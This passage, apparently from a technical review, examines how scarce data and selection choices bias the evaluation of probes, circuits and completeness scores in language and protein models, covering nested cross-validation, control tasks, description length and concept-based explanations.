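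They explain this with a simple calculation. If K settings are equally good and each error estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the lowest estimate is too low with probability 1 − (1/2)^K, assuming the estimates are independent. With ten settings, that is 99.9%. A full probe whose penalty is tuned this way also gets a score that is too good. So a small probe whose k and features were both chosen on the scored data has two advantages over an untuned full probe and one over a tuned one.

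### Nested cross-validation

The remedy is to treat every choice as part of training and to test the whole procedure on examples that influenced none of it. Nested cross-validation does this with two loops:

1. Set aside one portion of the examples for testing.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the remaining examples to choose k and the penalty, ranking the features afresh each time from the inner training examples alone.
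3. With the chosen settings, rank the features and train a probe on all the remaining examples, then score it once on the portion set aside.
4. Repeat until each portion has served as the test, and average the scores.

The full probe is evaluated in the same outer loop, with its own penalty tuned in the inner loop, so both probes are tested on the same held-out examples.

In Varma and Simon's experiment, nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2%, much closer to the true 50%. They attribute the excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but a smaller sample can't make meaningless features worse than guessing. A more likely reason is that leaving out a sample moves its class's average slightly away from it. *Improving the Robustness of Variable Selection and Predictive Performance* reports the same kind of correction for penalized regression. Scores from the cross-validation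 that had chosen the penalty were too high, especially with weak signals or small samples, and an outer loop brought them closer to scores on separate test data. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea, which predates both papers, to the statistician Stone.

A nested score measures the procedure rather than any one list of features, because each outer round may choose a different list. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that with thousands of genes to choose from, the new list will usually share only a few genes with the original. Comparing the lists from different rounds requires no extra training and is a useful check on claims about where the information is.

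### A good ranking and a good probe

Even an unbiased score for a small probe depends on both how well the ranking put informative neurons first and how well the probe used the neurons it received. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) separated these factors by giving each probe the rankings made by other methods. They studied grammatical properties such as tense and gender in nine languages, using three layers of multilingual BERT with 768 neurons each, for 156 combinations.

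Antverg and Belinkov ranked neurons in three ways. The first used the size of the weights in a linear probe. The second used a probe that modelled each class as a normal distribution, and added neurons one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the probe's performance. The third used no probe, only the differences between the classes' averages. They also tried each ranking in reverse order, along with a random ranking.

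In almost half of the combinations, proper rankings beat the random one, which beat the reversed ones, as expected. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the normal-distribution probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own best neurons. At other times the normal-distribution probe failed badly, and the linear probe beat it even when the linear probe used random or reversed rankings. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with the other probe's ranking than with its own.

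To judge a ranking, a researcher should hold the probe fixed and vary the neurons. Comparing a small probe with a full one also changes the number of weights, so it can't test the ranking.

Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model used the neurons on each list. They shifted the activations of highly ranked neurons towards the average for another class, which should, for example, make a masculine Spanish word feminine. The ranking based only on class averages was usually the most effective, although it had rarely been the best for probing. Shifting its top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in an early layer produced the right word in the opposite gender in 37% of predictions. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero changed almost nothing, which suggests that an ablation with little effect is poor evidence that the neurons are irrelevant.

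### What random subsets can establish

If selected neurons beat random sets of the same size under the same training and tuning, they are better than typical, but the selection may have missed many sets that are just as good. There are about 7 × 10⁴⁸ ways to choose ten neurons from Gemma's 348,160. A chosen set that beats each of 250 random sets is probably in roughly the top 1%, which contains more than 10⁴⁶ sets that might do as well.

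The comparison also depends on k, the number of neurons selected. Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared their selected neurons with 250 random sets, drawn from the same layers in the same proportions, at sizes from 4 to 256. The selected neurons' advantage was clearest at the smallest sizes. The H-Neurons control used as few as nine neurons, so it favours the selected neurons about as much as such a control can. A harder test would draw the comparison neurons from those that correlate strongly with the selected ones. Cavus and colleagues propose this for suppression experiments but have not yet done it.

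If random sets of neurons do as well as selected ones, the information isn't confined to any one set. But most neurons may still carry none of it. If only 5% of a layer's neurons are informative, a random set of 500 will almost always contain some (about 25 on average), whereas a random set of ten will contain none 60% of the time. The size at which random sets begin to do well therefore roughly indicates how common informative neurons are.

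The spread in accuracy between random feature sets is also informative. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, trained probes on 100 random halves of the features in each of 170 image models. Within the DINO family, the standard deviation of accuracy between halves averaged 0.05 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on the model generation and the task. Across all the models, this deviation was smaller when the representation suited the task well.

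Such results depend on which coordinates the researcher samples from. Raju took a representation in which the distances between inputs computed from two random halves of the features had a rank correlation of 0.903. Raju then rotated it so that each new feature was a principal component. The rotation preserved all the information and every distance computed from the full set of features, but the correlation between halves fell to nearly zero. Such a rotation wouldn't affect a full ridge probe, but probes on random subsets could do much better on one version than on the other.

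## What does the debate over probe complexity say about the full probe?

Around 2020, researchers who probed language models disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. They worried that a powerful probe would score too high by learning the task itself instead of reading out what the model had computed. A full probe that loses to a small one scores too low. These researchers also had much more data: one standard setup had 950,000 labelled words and 1,024 features per word, whereas the study of false medical answers had fewer than two examples per feature. Most of the measures they proposed correct for the kind of probe, not for a shortage of examples.

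### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe alone. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for each word's part of speech. For comparison they built a control task, in which every distinct word had one random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with such labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

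selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its slightly higher accuracy may reflect a greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Penalties on the weights and smaller training sets could also raise selectivity.

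The control task is informative because the same words appear in training and in testing. The medical questions don't repeat, so a probe trained on a random label for each question would learn nothing that helps on the test questions, and the control AUROC would be about 0.5 for both the full layer and 500 neurons. BioMistral's selectivities would then be 0.269 and 0.307, the same as its scores minus the usual floor of 0.5, and their ratio would still be 114%. The need for repeated inputs matters for current practice because *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes control tasks simply as random labels for inputs.

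A better control keeps any structure a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The paper trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the controls' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

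The equivalent control in the medical case would shuffle the labels within each of the four question sets. The control probe on the full layer would then have as many unreliable weights as the real probe, so subtracting its score should offset part of the full probe's disadvantage. The subtraction would also remove what both probes gain by recognising the question set.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputed the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. If it did, the paper argued, the probe should learn the task's random tags equally well from any representation. The paper's own probe, which prompted the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had found the opposite.

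### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They treated probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

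H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected log loss on new examples is never below it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information R contains about T. A probe with lower expected loss gives a tighter bound, however complex it is. In this framework there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it.

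They also objected to selectivity itself. The ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's tag. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favors ones that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memorising.

If the goal is to estimate mutual information, a small probe beating the full probe means only that the full probe gave a looser bound. The full representation contains the part the small probe uses, so a lower bound on the part's information is also a lower bound on the whole's. If the small probe leaves 0.6 bits of uncertainty and the full probe leaves 0.7, the full representation leaves at most 0.6.

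Pimentel and colleagues encountered this situation themselves when they compared vectors from BERT, which depend on the whole sentence, with vectors from fastText, which depend only on the word. In principle, one can recover the word from its BERT vector and look up its fastText vector, so the fastText vector can't contain more information about the word's part of speech. Yet in six of 11 languages, the probe on fastText predicted part of speech better. In Turkish, it left 0.23 bits of uncertainty out of an initial 3.03, compared with 0.36 for BERT.

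They blamed the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. The amount of data alone doesn't predict where this happened, since BERT lost in Finnish with 162,584 training words and won in Marathi with 2,997. (The Marathi test had only 412 words, so that result is less certain.)

The theory also implies that if every sentence gives a different set of BERT vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about the language and nothing about BERT. The paper acknowledged this problem and concluded that researchers needed a measure of how easily a probe can extract the information.

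### Accuracy against complexity

Later that year, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, proposed reporting accuracy and complexity together. They trained many probes on each representation and kept those on the Pareto frontier, where no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Considering simplicity alone gave the absurd result that the best representation was a code that merely identified the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, that code and fastText both beat BERT at predicting parts of speech at every level of complexity.

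Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy, because looking up each word in a table built from the training labels was 86% accurate in English. BERT had a clear advantage on a harder task, working out the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. The area under its frontier in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText.

If complexity means the number of features, a small probe that beats the full one is both simpler and more accurate, and the full probe drops off the frontier. The paper's own complexity measures treat the two probes quite differently:

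- **Rank** is the number of independent directions that a probe reads. A linear probe for a yes/no property reads only one, so 500 neurons and 14,336 neurons both give a rank of 1.
- **Nuclear norm** measures the overall size of the weights. For a single set of weights it equals their length as a vector, so a heavily penalized full probe can count as simpler than a lightly penalized small one.
- **Accuracy on shuffled training labels** measures how well a probe can memorise, and it depends directly on p/n. By Cover's count, an unpenalized linear probe on the full medical layers could fit almost any labels perfectly. A least-squares probe on 500 of BioMistral's neurons would fit only about 57% of balanced random labels.

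Researchers can use the shuffled-label score to check whether the full probe has too many features for its data, but not to estimate how well that probe would do with more data. The original experiments did not have this problem. Pimentel and colleagues noted that their linear probes had few features and large training sets, so any regularization should hurt them. In the medical study, simplifying the full probe could make it more accurate.

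Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, built several of these measures into a software toolkit. They advised researchers to compare representations of the same size where possible, because a smaller one may reach its best accuracy with a simpler probe and so look better. Comparing 500 selected neurons with 500 random ones follows this advice, but comparing either set with the full layer does not.

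### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how many bits it takes to send someone the labels if that person already has the representations. Their online code works as follows:

1. Alice has the representations and the labels, and Bob has only the representations. They agree on the type of probe, the training method and the random seed.
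2. Alice sends a first small block of labels without using a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
3. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability q costs −log₂ q bits, which is 0.15 bits for q = 0.9 and 3.3 bits for q = 0.1.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label. The total number of bits is the description length.

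Alice never has to send the probe's weights, because Bob can train an identical probe. Sample size matters at every step, since the number of bits needed to send each block depends on how well a probe does after training on the earlier ones. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and the total sent roughly doubled with each new block, so their first probe had about 950 examples for 1,024 features and their last had about 475,000.

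Code length distinguished real labels from random ones even where accuracy did not. ELMo's lowest layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence. A probe on that layer scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones, because a word's real part of speech can change with context. But the code for the random tags was 302 kilobits long, versus 173 for the real tags, because the probe had to learn each word's random tag separately. Voita and Titov also tried a code whose length directly includes the description of the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

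The earlier 200-feature example shows how the online code scores a small probe and a full one. Suppose there are 4,000 examples, the full probe uses the best ridge penalty at every stage, and the small probe uses the 20 strong features. The labels are numbers, and each takes more bits to send as the squared error of its prediction rises.

| Examples already sent | Examples in next block | Average squared error, 200 features | Average squared error, 20 features |
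|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 125 | 125 | 1.735 | 1.312 |
| 250 | 250 | 1.554 | 1.196 |
| 500 | 500 | 1.351 | 1.146 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.193 | 1.122 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.099 | 1.111 |
| **Total squared error** | | **4,921** | **4,631** |

By the last block the full probe predicts better, but its code is still about 210 bits longer in total because it predicted much worse on the earlier blocks. The small probe's code remains shorter even after adding the roughly 90 bits Alice would need to tell Bob which 20 of the 200 features to use. If the dataset keeps doubling, the full probe's code becomes shorter somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 examples, though its error falls below the small probe's at about 1,750.

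So description length reflects p/n without correcting for it. It counts the full probe's slow learning against it, which is reasonable when measuring how easily someone could learn to read the property, but misleading when measuring how much the representation contains. Including the bits needed to name the features is useful in either case, because it penalizes searching through many subsets.

### Usable information

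Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a permitted family of predictors. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors with errors of a fixed size, usable information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the label.

In the 200-feature example, where the labels have a variance of 2, the usable information is 1.0 for the full set and 0.9 for the 20 strong features. Unpenalized probes trained on 500 examples would give estimates of 0.33 and 0.85. The true values are based on the best possible weights, so they don't depend on the number of examples. An estimate that ranks the small set above the full one must therefore be wrong.

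Xu and colleagues estimate the quantity from the lowest loss on the sample itself, whereas the usual practice in probing is to use the loss on new examples. Extra features can't reduce Xu and colleagues' estimate, but they can inflate it by letting the probe fit noise in the sample.

Their theory gives a limit on how far the estimate can be from the truth, which depends on sample size. For linear predictors with bounded weights, the limit shrinks with the square root of the sample size n and grows with the squared length of the input vectors, which is about p, the number of features, if every feature has a variance of 1. For BioMistral's full layer, the limit would be over 600 at 95% confidence. The usable information about a label coded as 0 or 1 is at most 0.25 in this setting, so the limit is of no practical help there.

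*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still uses the definition, applying it to compare representations. It points out that a property stored in a highly nonlinear form may have high mutual information but little usable information.

### When the estimate falls but the information cannot

Intrinsic probing looks for the dimensions of a representation that encode a property, which requires scoring many subsets of dimensions. To avoid training a new probe for each subset, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, modelled the vectors in each class, such as past-tense and present-tense verbs, as a multivariate normal distribution. After estimating the means and covariances once for all the dimensions, they could obtain a probe for any subset by picking out the relevant entries. They used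 this method to study grammatical properties in 36 languages, adding dimensions one at a time up to 50.

Adding a dimension can never reduce the true mutual information. But for grammatical case, the probe's estimates rose and then fell as dimensions were added. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suggested that the probe might be overfitting or that the vectors might not follow a normal distribution. They responded by assigning each set of dimensions the highest estimate for any of its subsets, which is valid for a lower bound and keeps the reported curve from falling.

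They concluded that about 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions were typically enough to encode a property, and that adding more helped little. The probe may have caused some of that levelling off, since it became less reliable as dimensions were added.

Two years later, in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) tested the same Gaussian probe on random subsets of BERT's dimensions, for 29 combinations of language and property. They reported normalized mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about the label that the probe removes. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that uses only the class frequencies scores 0. For six of these combinations, they also trained a new probe on each subset.

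| Dimensions | Gaussian probe, information | Gaussian probe, accuracy | Retrained probe, information (six combinations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.15 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 50 | −1.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 100 | −3.97 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 250 | −61.70 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 500 | −413.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 768 (all) | −1,067.08 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The Gaussian probe's information score collapsed while its accuracy hardly changed, because log loss has no upper limit for confident mistakes. For a property with two equally common values, a score of −1,067 means an average loss of 1,068 bits per word. If the 87% of answers that were correct added almost no loss, each wrong answer would add about 8,200 bits. The standard deviation was 2,420, so a few combinations probably account for most of the average. A faithfulness ratio based on accuracy would show the full probe about level with the 250-dimension one, but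 a ratio based on information would be meaningless because its denominator would be a large negative number.

The retrained probe's steady rise shows that the extra dimensions were useful and that there was enough data for a simpler probe to benefit from them. It does not show whether the Gaussian probe failed because its model was wrong or because it had too little data. The Gaussian probe must estimate far more numbers, 65 per class for 10 dimensions and 296,064 for all 768.

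If the vectors were normally distributed, the error from estimating 65 numbers from 1,000 examples per class would be only about 0.05 bits per word. The negative score at 10 dimensions is therefore mostly evidence of a wrong model rather than of estimation error, unless the classes were very small. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also found pairs of dimensions that were clearly not normally distributed.

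At 768 dimensions, scarce data could have a much larger effect. Even with a correct model, estimation error could make the probe worse by over 1,000 bits per word with 1,000 examples per class, but only by tens of bits with 10,000. So the collapse could come from scarce data, from vectors that aren't normally distributed, or from both. Training the Gaussian probe on increasing amounts of data would help tell these causes apart, since more data reduces estimation error but doesn't make the vectors normally distributed.

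### Quadratic probes

The Gaussian probe is a kind of quadratic probe, because its score includes products of pairs of features. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for using such probes. Under certain conditions, two language models that always produce the same outputs have final-layer representations that differ only by an affine map, a linear transformation plus a shift. Lee and Kondor argue that a probe family should therefore be able to express the same predictions after any such map. They prove that the only families with this property and a limited number of free weights are polynomials up to a fixed degree, such as linear probes (degree 1) and quadratic probes (degree 2).

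A quadratic probe can read properties that no linear probe can. In one test, two hidden features were each +1 or −1, and the label recorded whether they were equal. No weighted sum of the features predicts this label, but their product gives it exactly. The linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, and the quadratic probe was always right. A linear probe would fail on such a property whatever the value of p/n, so more data would not help.

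The drawback of a full quadratic probe is its number of weights. With d features it has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 weights, so the number grows with the square of d. It has 1,891 weights with 60 features, and would have about 103 million with the 14,336 neurons of a BioMistral layer.

Lee and Kondor found signs of overfitting even with 60 features. They trained 30 linear probes on single words, applied each to a subject and a verb, and used the resulting 60 scores to predict whether the two words agreed in number. They compared three ways of combining the scores in Pythia models of three sizes. The middle one in the table is a restricted quadratic probe with fewer than 200 coefficients, which multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear part.

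| Model | Linear | Restricted quadratic | Full quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 |

The full quadratic probe could have fitted exactly the same function as the restricted one, yet its test AUROC was about 8 points lower. Its training AUROC was at least 0.995, so it had overfitted. All three probes received the same 60 features, so a full probe can score lower because it has too many weights, even when the features are the same.

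A restriction to a few chosen coordinates, however, depends on the coordinate system. Lee and Kondor fitted a full quadratic probe and a sparse one, limited to 50 terms, to data with 64 features, then applied random affine maps to the features. They could convert the full probe to the new coordinates with no loss of accuracy. The sparse probe, still limited to the same 50 terms, fell to an average R² of −18.3.

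## What goes wrong when a circuit is judged through a trained probe?

A circuit's score through a trained probe depends on both how well the circuit reproduces the model's activations and how good the probe's weights are. If the probe learned from too few examples, a circuit can outscore the whole model for the same reason a small probe can outscore a full one. This effect is hard to tell apart from a real improvement, as with ProtoMech, the method Tsui and colleagues used to trace circuits in the protein model ESM2.

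### How ProtoMech scores a circuit

Tsui and colleagues used a version of ESM2 with six layers and 320 coordinates per layer. Each layer contains a block called an MLP, which transforms the activations at each position in the protein separately. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all six blocks using 3,200 latents per layer, of which at most 16 are active at any position. A latent contributes to the rebuilt MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. They then traced circuits as follows:

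1. Train a probe on the original output of the final MLP. To recognise members of a protein family, they used logistic regression on the output averaged over the protein. To predict how mutations change a protein's function, they used a small convolutional network.
2. Rank the latents by how much each contributes to the probe's output, measured as the latent's activation times the gradient and summed over a validation set.
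3. Add the top latents in batches of 32, rebuild the final output from them, and give it to the same probe without retraining. Stop when the score reaches 70% of the original. If all the latents together fall short of 70%, stop at the score they do reach.

The table gives average scores. The function scores are Spearman correlations, which compare the predicted and measured rankings of mutants.

| Task | Original output | All latents | Circuit |
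|---|---|---|---|
| Protein family (F1) | 0.92 | 0.82 (89%) | 0.73 (79%) |
| Function (Spearman) | 0.50 | 0.41 (82%) | 0.38 (74%) |

The circuits had about 150 latents on average for families and 167 for function, which is less than 1% of the 19,200 available.

These percentages also depend on how much of the original model the researchers left in place. Tsui and colleagues took the outputs of the attention heads from the original ESM2. When they instead recomputed attention from the rebuilt activations, errors built up from layer to layer and performance fell substantially. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar dependence in language models. A model that runs entirely on a transcoder's imitations agrees with the original's top prediction on only about 50% of prompts. If the researcher freezes the attention patterns from a given prompt and adds back the transcoder's error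 at each layer, the match on that prompt is exact by construction.

### Circuits that beat the original model

Some circuits outscored the model they came from, mostly on tasks where the model did badly. On family tasks where the original model's output had an F1 below 0.5, the circuits averaged 0.43 and the original model 0.39. On function tasks, 37% of circuits beat the original model. The main text gives this figure without qualification, but an appendix appears to restrict it to tasks where the original model's correlation was below 0.2.

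Tsui and colleagues attribute these reversals to denoising. They think that passing ESM2's computation through a few sparse latents filters out noise irrelevant to the task, and that ProtoMech might even make protein models more robust.

Their results only weakly support this explanation. If the sparse latents did the filtering, rebuilding the output from all of them should help too, but that raised the average F1 only from 0.39 to 0.40. The circuits' scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.27, so it would take about 175 families or more to clearly distinguish a lead of 0.04 from zero.

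Both scores are also close to what a useless probe could get. Each family's dataset contained four times as many non-members as members, so a probe that labels every protein a member has a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.33. When the original scores 0.39, the 70% target is 0.27, so a circuit that made the probe label everything a member would pass. The circuits' average is 110% of the original's when scores are measured from zero, but about 170% when they are measured from 0.33, because the original is only 0.06 above that floor.

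### Noise in the probe

An overfitted probe would produce the same pattern as denoising. A family with 50 members gives 225 training examples for 320 features. Families with 71 or fewer members have at least as many features as examples, so a linear probe can fit almost any labels perfectly. The low-scoring group included families of every size. Tsui and colleagues report no tuning of the probe's penalty.

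In the earlier example with 200 features, the unpenalized full probe trained on 500 examples has an R² of 0.166. If we freeze its weights and set the 180 weak features to their average of zero, the remaining error consists of the noise (1), the lost signal (0.1) and the errors in the 20 remaining weights (20/299 = 0.067), so R² rises to 1 − 1.167/2 = 0.417. This "circuit" scores 252% of the full probe's R². With unlimited training data, it would score 90%.

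Deleting the weak features removed noise in the probe's weights, which were estimated from 500 labelled examples, rather than noise in the representation. ProtoMech may do something similar if its rebuilt output leaves out directions in which the probe has poorly estimated weights. This would help most where the original probe is poor, which is also where Tsui and colleagues saw the most reversals.

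The choice of F1 adds another possibility, because F1 depends on the score threshold above which the probe answers "yes". A rebuilt output that shifts every protein's score by the same amount can raise F1 without changing how the proteins are ranked.

### Noise in the test

The search's stopping rule could also favour the circuits. Tsui and colleagues say they computed all F1 scores on the test set, which implies that the search stopped based on test scores. If so, it recorded each circuit as soon as its score was high enough, and some of those scores would have been high by chance. This selection bias is milder than the bias from reporting the best of many circuits.

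The search stops at 70%, so a circuit can end above 100% only if a single batch of 32 latents raised it from below 70% to above 100%. On a small test set, one protein can make that difference. A family of 50 leaves at most 25 proteins for testing, five of them members. A probe that finds two members and raises three false alarms has an F1 of 0.40, and finding one more member raises it to 0.55.

Grouping tasks by a low original score causes regression to the mean. Some tasks fall below 0.5 because chance lowered the original's score on that test set, and the circuit's score need not have dropped as much. Suppose the original and the circuit both have a true F1 of 0.55 on every task, with measurement errors of 0.10. On tasks where the original scores below 0.5, it would average 0.44, while the circuits would average 0.55 if their errors were independent of the original's. The errors are probably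 correlated, since both are tested on the same proteins. With a correlation of 0.7, the circuits would average 0.47, still 0.03 above the original.

Regression to the mean alone may not explain the result, because circuits usually score lower than the original. If they also kept 79% of the original's score on the weak tasks, they would average 0.31, leaving a gap of 0.12 to explain. But several sources of error can contribute at once.

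The 37% figure for function tasks needs even less explanation, because circuits would win about half the time if they and the originals were equally good and differed only by chance. Chance differences can also be large here. The smallest dataset has 80 single mutants, so each of its five test portions has 16, and a correlation measured on 16 mutants is typically off by about 0.26.

### A control for the rival explanations

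A single rerun could separate these explanations if it made the following changes one at a time:

| Change | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Group the tasks using one set of proteins and compare scores on another | Regression to the mean |
| Decide when to stop using validation proteins only | Selection of lucky circuits |
| Tune the original probe's penalty on validation proteins | Overfitted probe |
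| Report AUROC alongside F1 | Shifted threshold |

If the circuits' lead disappears after one of these changes, the matching explanation is probably correct. Tuning the probe matters most because it is the only change that separates noise in ESM2's representation from noise in the probe's weights. A circuit that still beat a tuned probe on fresh proteins would be good evidence for denoising. A quicker check is to compare families by size. If overfitting is the cause, the lead should shrink as families grow, because larger families give the probe more examples.

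### Completeness after refitting

Scarce data can also distort the removal test for completeness. With probes, a researcher can remove the chosen features, train a new probe on the others and compute

completeness = 1 − (score without the features / score of the full probe).

Higher completeness is better here, unlike in the version Marks and colleagues used for circuits. Completeness is 100% if removing the features leaves nothing.

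In the 200-feature example, removing the 20 strong features leaves 180 weak ones with a tenth of the signal. The removed signal acts as noise, so a least-squares probe on the weak features has an error of 1.9 × (n − 1)/(n − 181). With 500 examples, this is 1.9 × 499/319 = 2.972, which gives an R² of −0.486. Completeness is then 1 − (−0.486/0.166), or 394%.

| Examples (n) | R², all 200 features | R², the 180 weak features | Completeness of the 20 |
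|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.166 | −0.486 | 394% |
| 1,000 | 0.375 | −0.159 | 142% |
| 2,001 | 0.444 | −0.044 | 110% |
| 5,000 | 0.479 | 0.015 | 97% |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.05 | 90% |

The true completeness is 90%, because the other features contain a tenth of the signal. With fewer than about 3,600 examples, the probe on those features does worse than guessing the average, so completeness exceeds 100%. The 394% is higher than the same features' faithfulness of 258%, because scarce data now lowers the numerator as well as the denominator.

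Tuning the penalty removes the absurd values but not the bias. With 500 examples and the best ridge penalty for each probe, completeness is about 98%, which is still too high because 500 examples are too few to learn much from 180 weak features. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the 20 features contain nearly all the information.

Freezing the full probe instead of refitting it does not help either. When features are independent, each adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to a frozen linear probe's R². The contributions of the part and the rest therefore sum to the full score, so completeness always equals faithfulness and adds no information. In the example, both are 252% with 500 examples.

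Refitted completeness can also greatly understate how much the original probe relied on a set of features. In the medical study by Vankadaru and colleagues, a probe could do about as well with any few hundred neurons as with the whole layer. A probe refitted after removing 500 neurons would still have more than 10,000 to learn from and would probably do about as well as before. The 500 neurons would then have a completeness near 0%, although their faithfulness was between 102% and 114%.

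### Completeness for concepts

Research on image classifiers uses a ratio of the same form. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to know whether a set of human-readable concepts, such as "grass" or "oval head", was enough to account for a network's predictions. They represent each concept as a direction in a layer's activations, and an input's concept scores measure how strongly its activations point in those directions. They define

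completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing).

Despite its name, this is closer to faithfulness.

To compute accuracy from concept scores, Yeh and colleagues train a small network with 500 hidden units to turn the scores back into a full set of activations. They then pass these activations through the model's later layers, which stay frozen. They preferred this to training an entirely new classifier because it takes the model's own weights into account and requires less computation.

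On film reviews, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. The model was 90% accurate and guessing gives 50%, so the concepts gave an accuracy of about 89%. *CEBaB* (2022) applied the same score to language models that judge restaurant reviews, and four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise) scored above 0.9 for every model.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate their definition with a model whose answer depends on whether an odd number of features are on. Someone who knows all but one of the features can still only guess the answer, so that set has a completeness of 0. But under the removal test, each feature alone would count as 100% complete, because removing any one of them ruins the prediction.

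The concept score can also exceed 100%. In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2022) adapted it to detectors that flag images unlike a classifier's training data, using AUROC with a floor of 0.5. They note that the score is meant to lie between 0 and 1, but this isn't guaranteed because the concept version may outperform the original. One reason is that the concept version, which is scored in the numerator, uses a mapping trained on the task, while the original activations go straight to the later layers. If researchers gave the full activations a trained mapping too, the best possible concept version could not outperform the best possible full version, just as the best small probe cannot outperform the best full one.

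A score near 100% can also occur when the concepts don't closely match the model, because Yeh and colleagues measure accuracy against the true labels rather than the model's own answers. On the film reviews, the model was wrong 10% of the time and predictions from the concepts were wrong about 11% of the time. If they were wrong on entirely different reviews, they would disagree on about 21% of all reviews.

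Choi and colleagues found such a mismatch in concepts they learned for a classifier of 50 kinds of animals, using Yeh and colleagues' method. The concepts' completeness was 0.98 to 0.99 for naming the animal, but only 0.67 to 0.77 for five detectors of unfamiliar images that used the same rebuilt activations. Distortions in the rebuilt activations hardly affected the most likely label but did affect the detectors. When they added training terms that penalized differences on each image and encouraged the concepts to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, completeness for the detectors rose to between 0.94 and 0.97.

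Some researchers drop the comparison with the model. *GCExplainer* (2021) finds concepts in networks that process graphs. It then trains a new classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict the label from those concepts, and reports the classifier's accuracy as completeness. This score can't exceed 100%, but it measures how well the concepts predict the label and gives little evidence of whether the network's later layers could use them.

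Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, use the model's own outputs as the target. Their completeness error is the smallest average difference between those outputs and anything that could be computed from the concepts. It can't fall below zero, and a concept version that corrected the model's mistakes would count as less complete. They also prove that

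completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

Fidelity error is how much the model's outputs change when its later layers receive the rebuilt activations instead of the original ones. L is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the activations. If L is 3 and the rebuilt activations are off by 0.1 on average, the outputs are off by at most 0.3 on average. The same bound applies to a frozen linear probe, with L equal to the length of its weight vector. Overfitting tends to make the weights larger, which weakens the guarantee.

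### Tracing the circuit behind a probe

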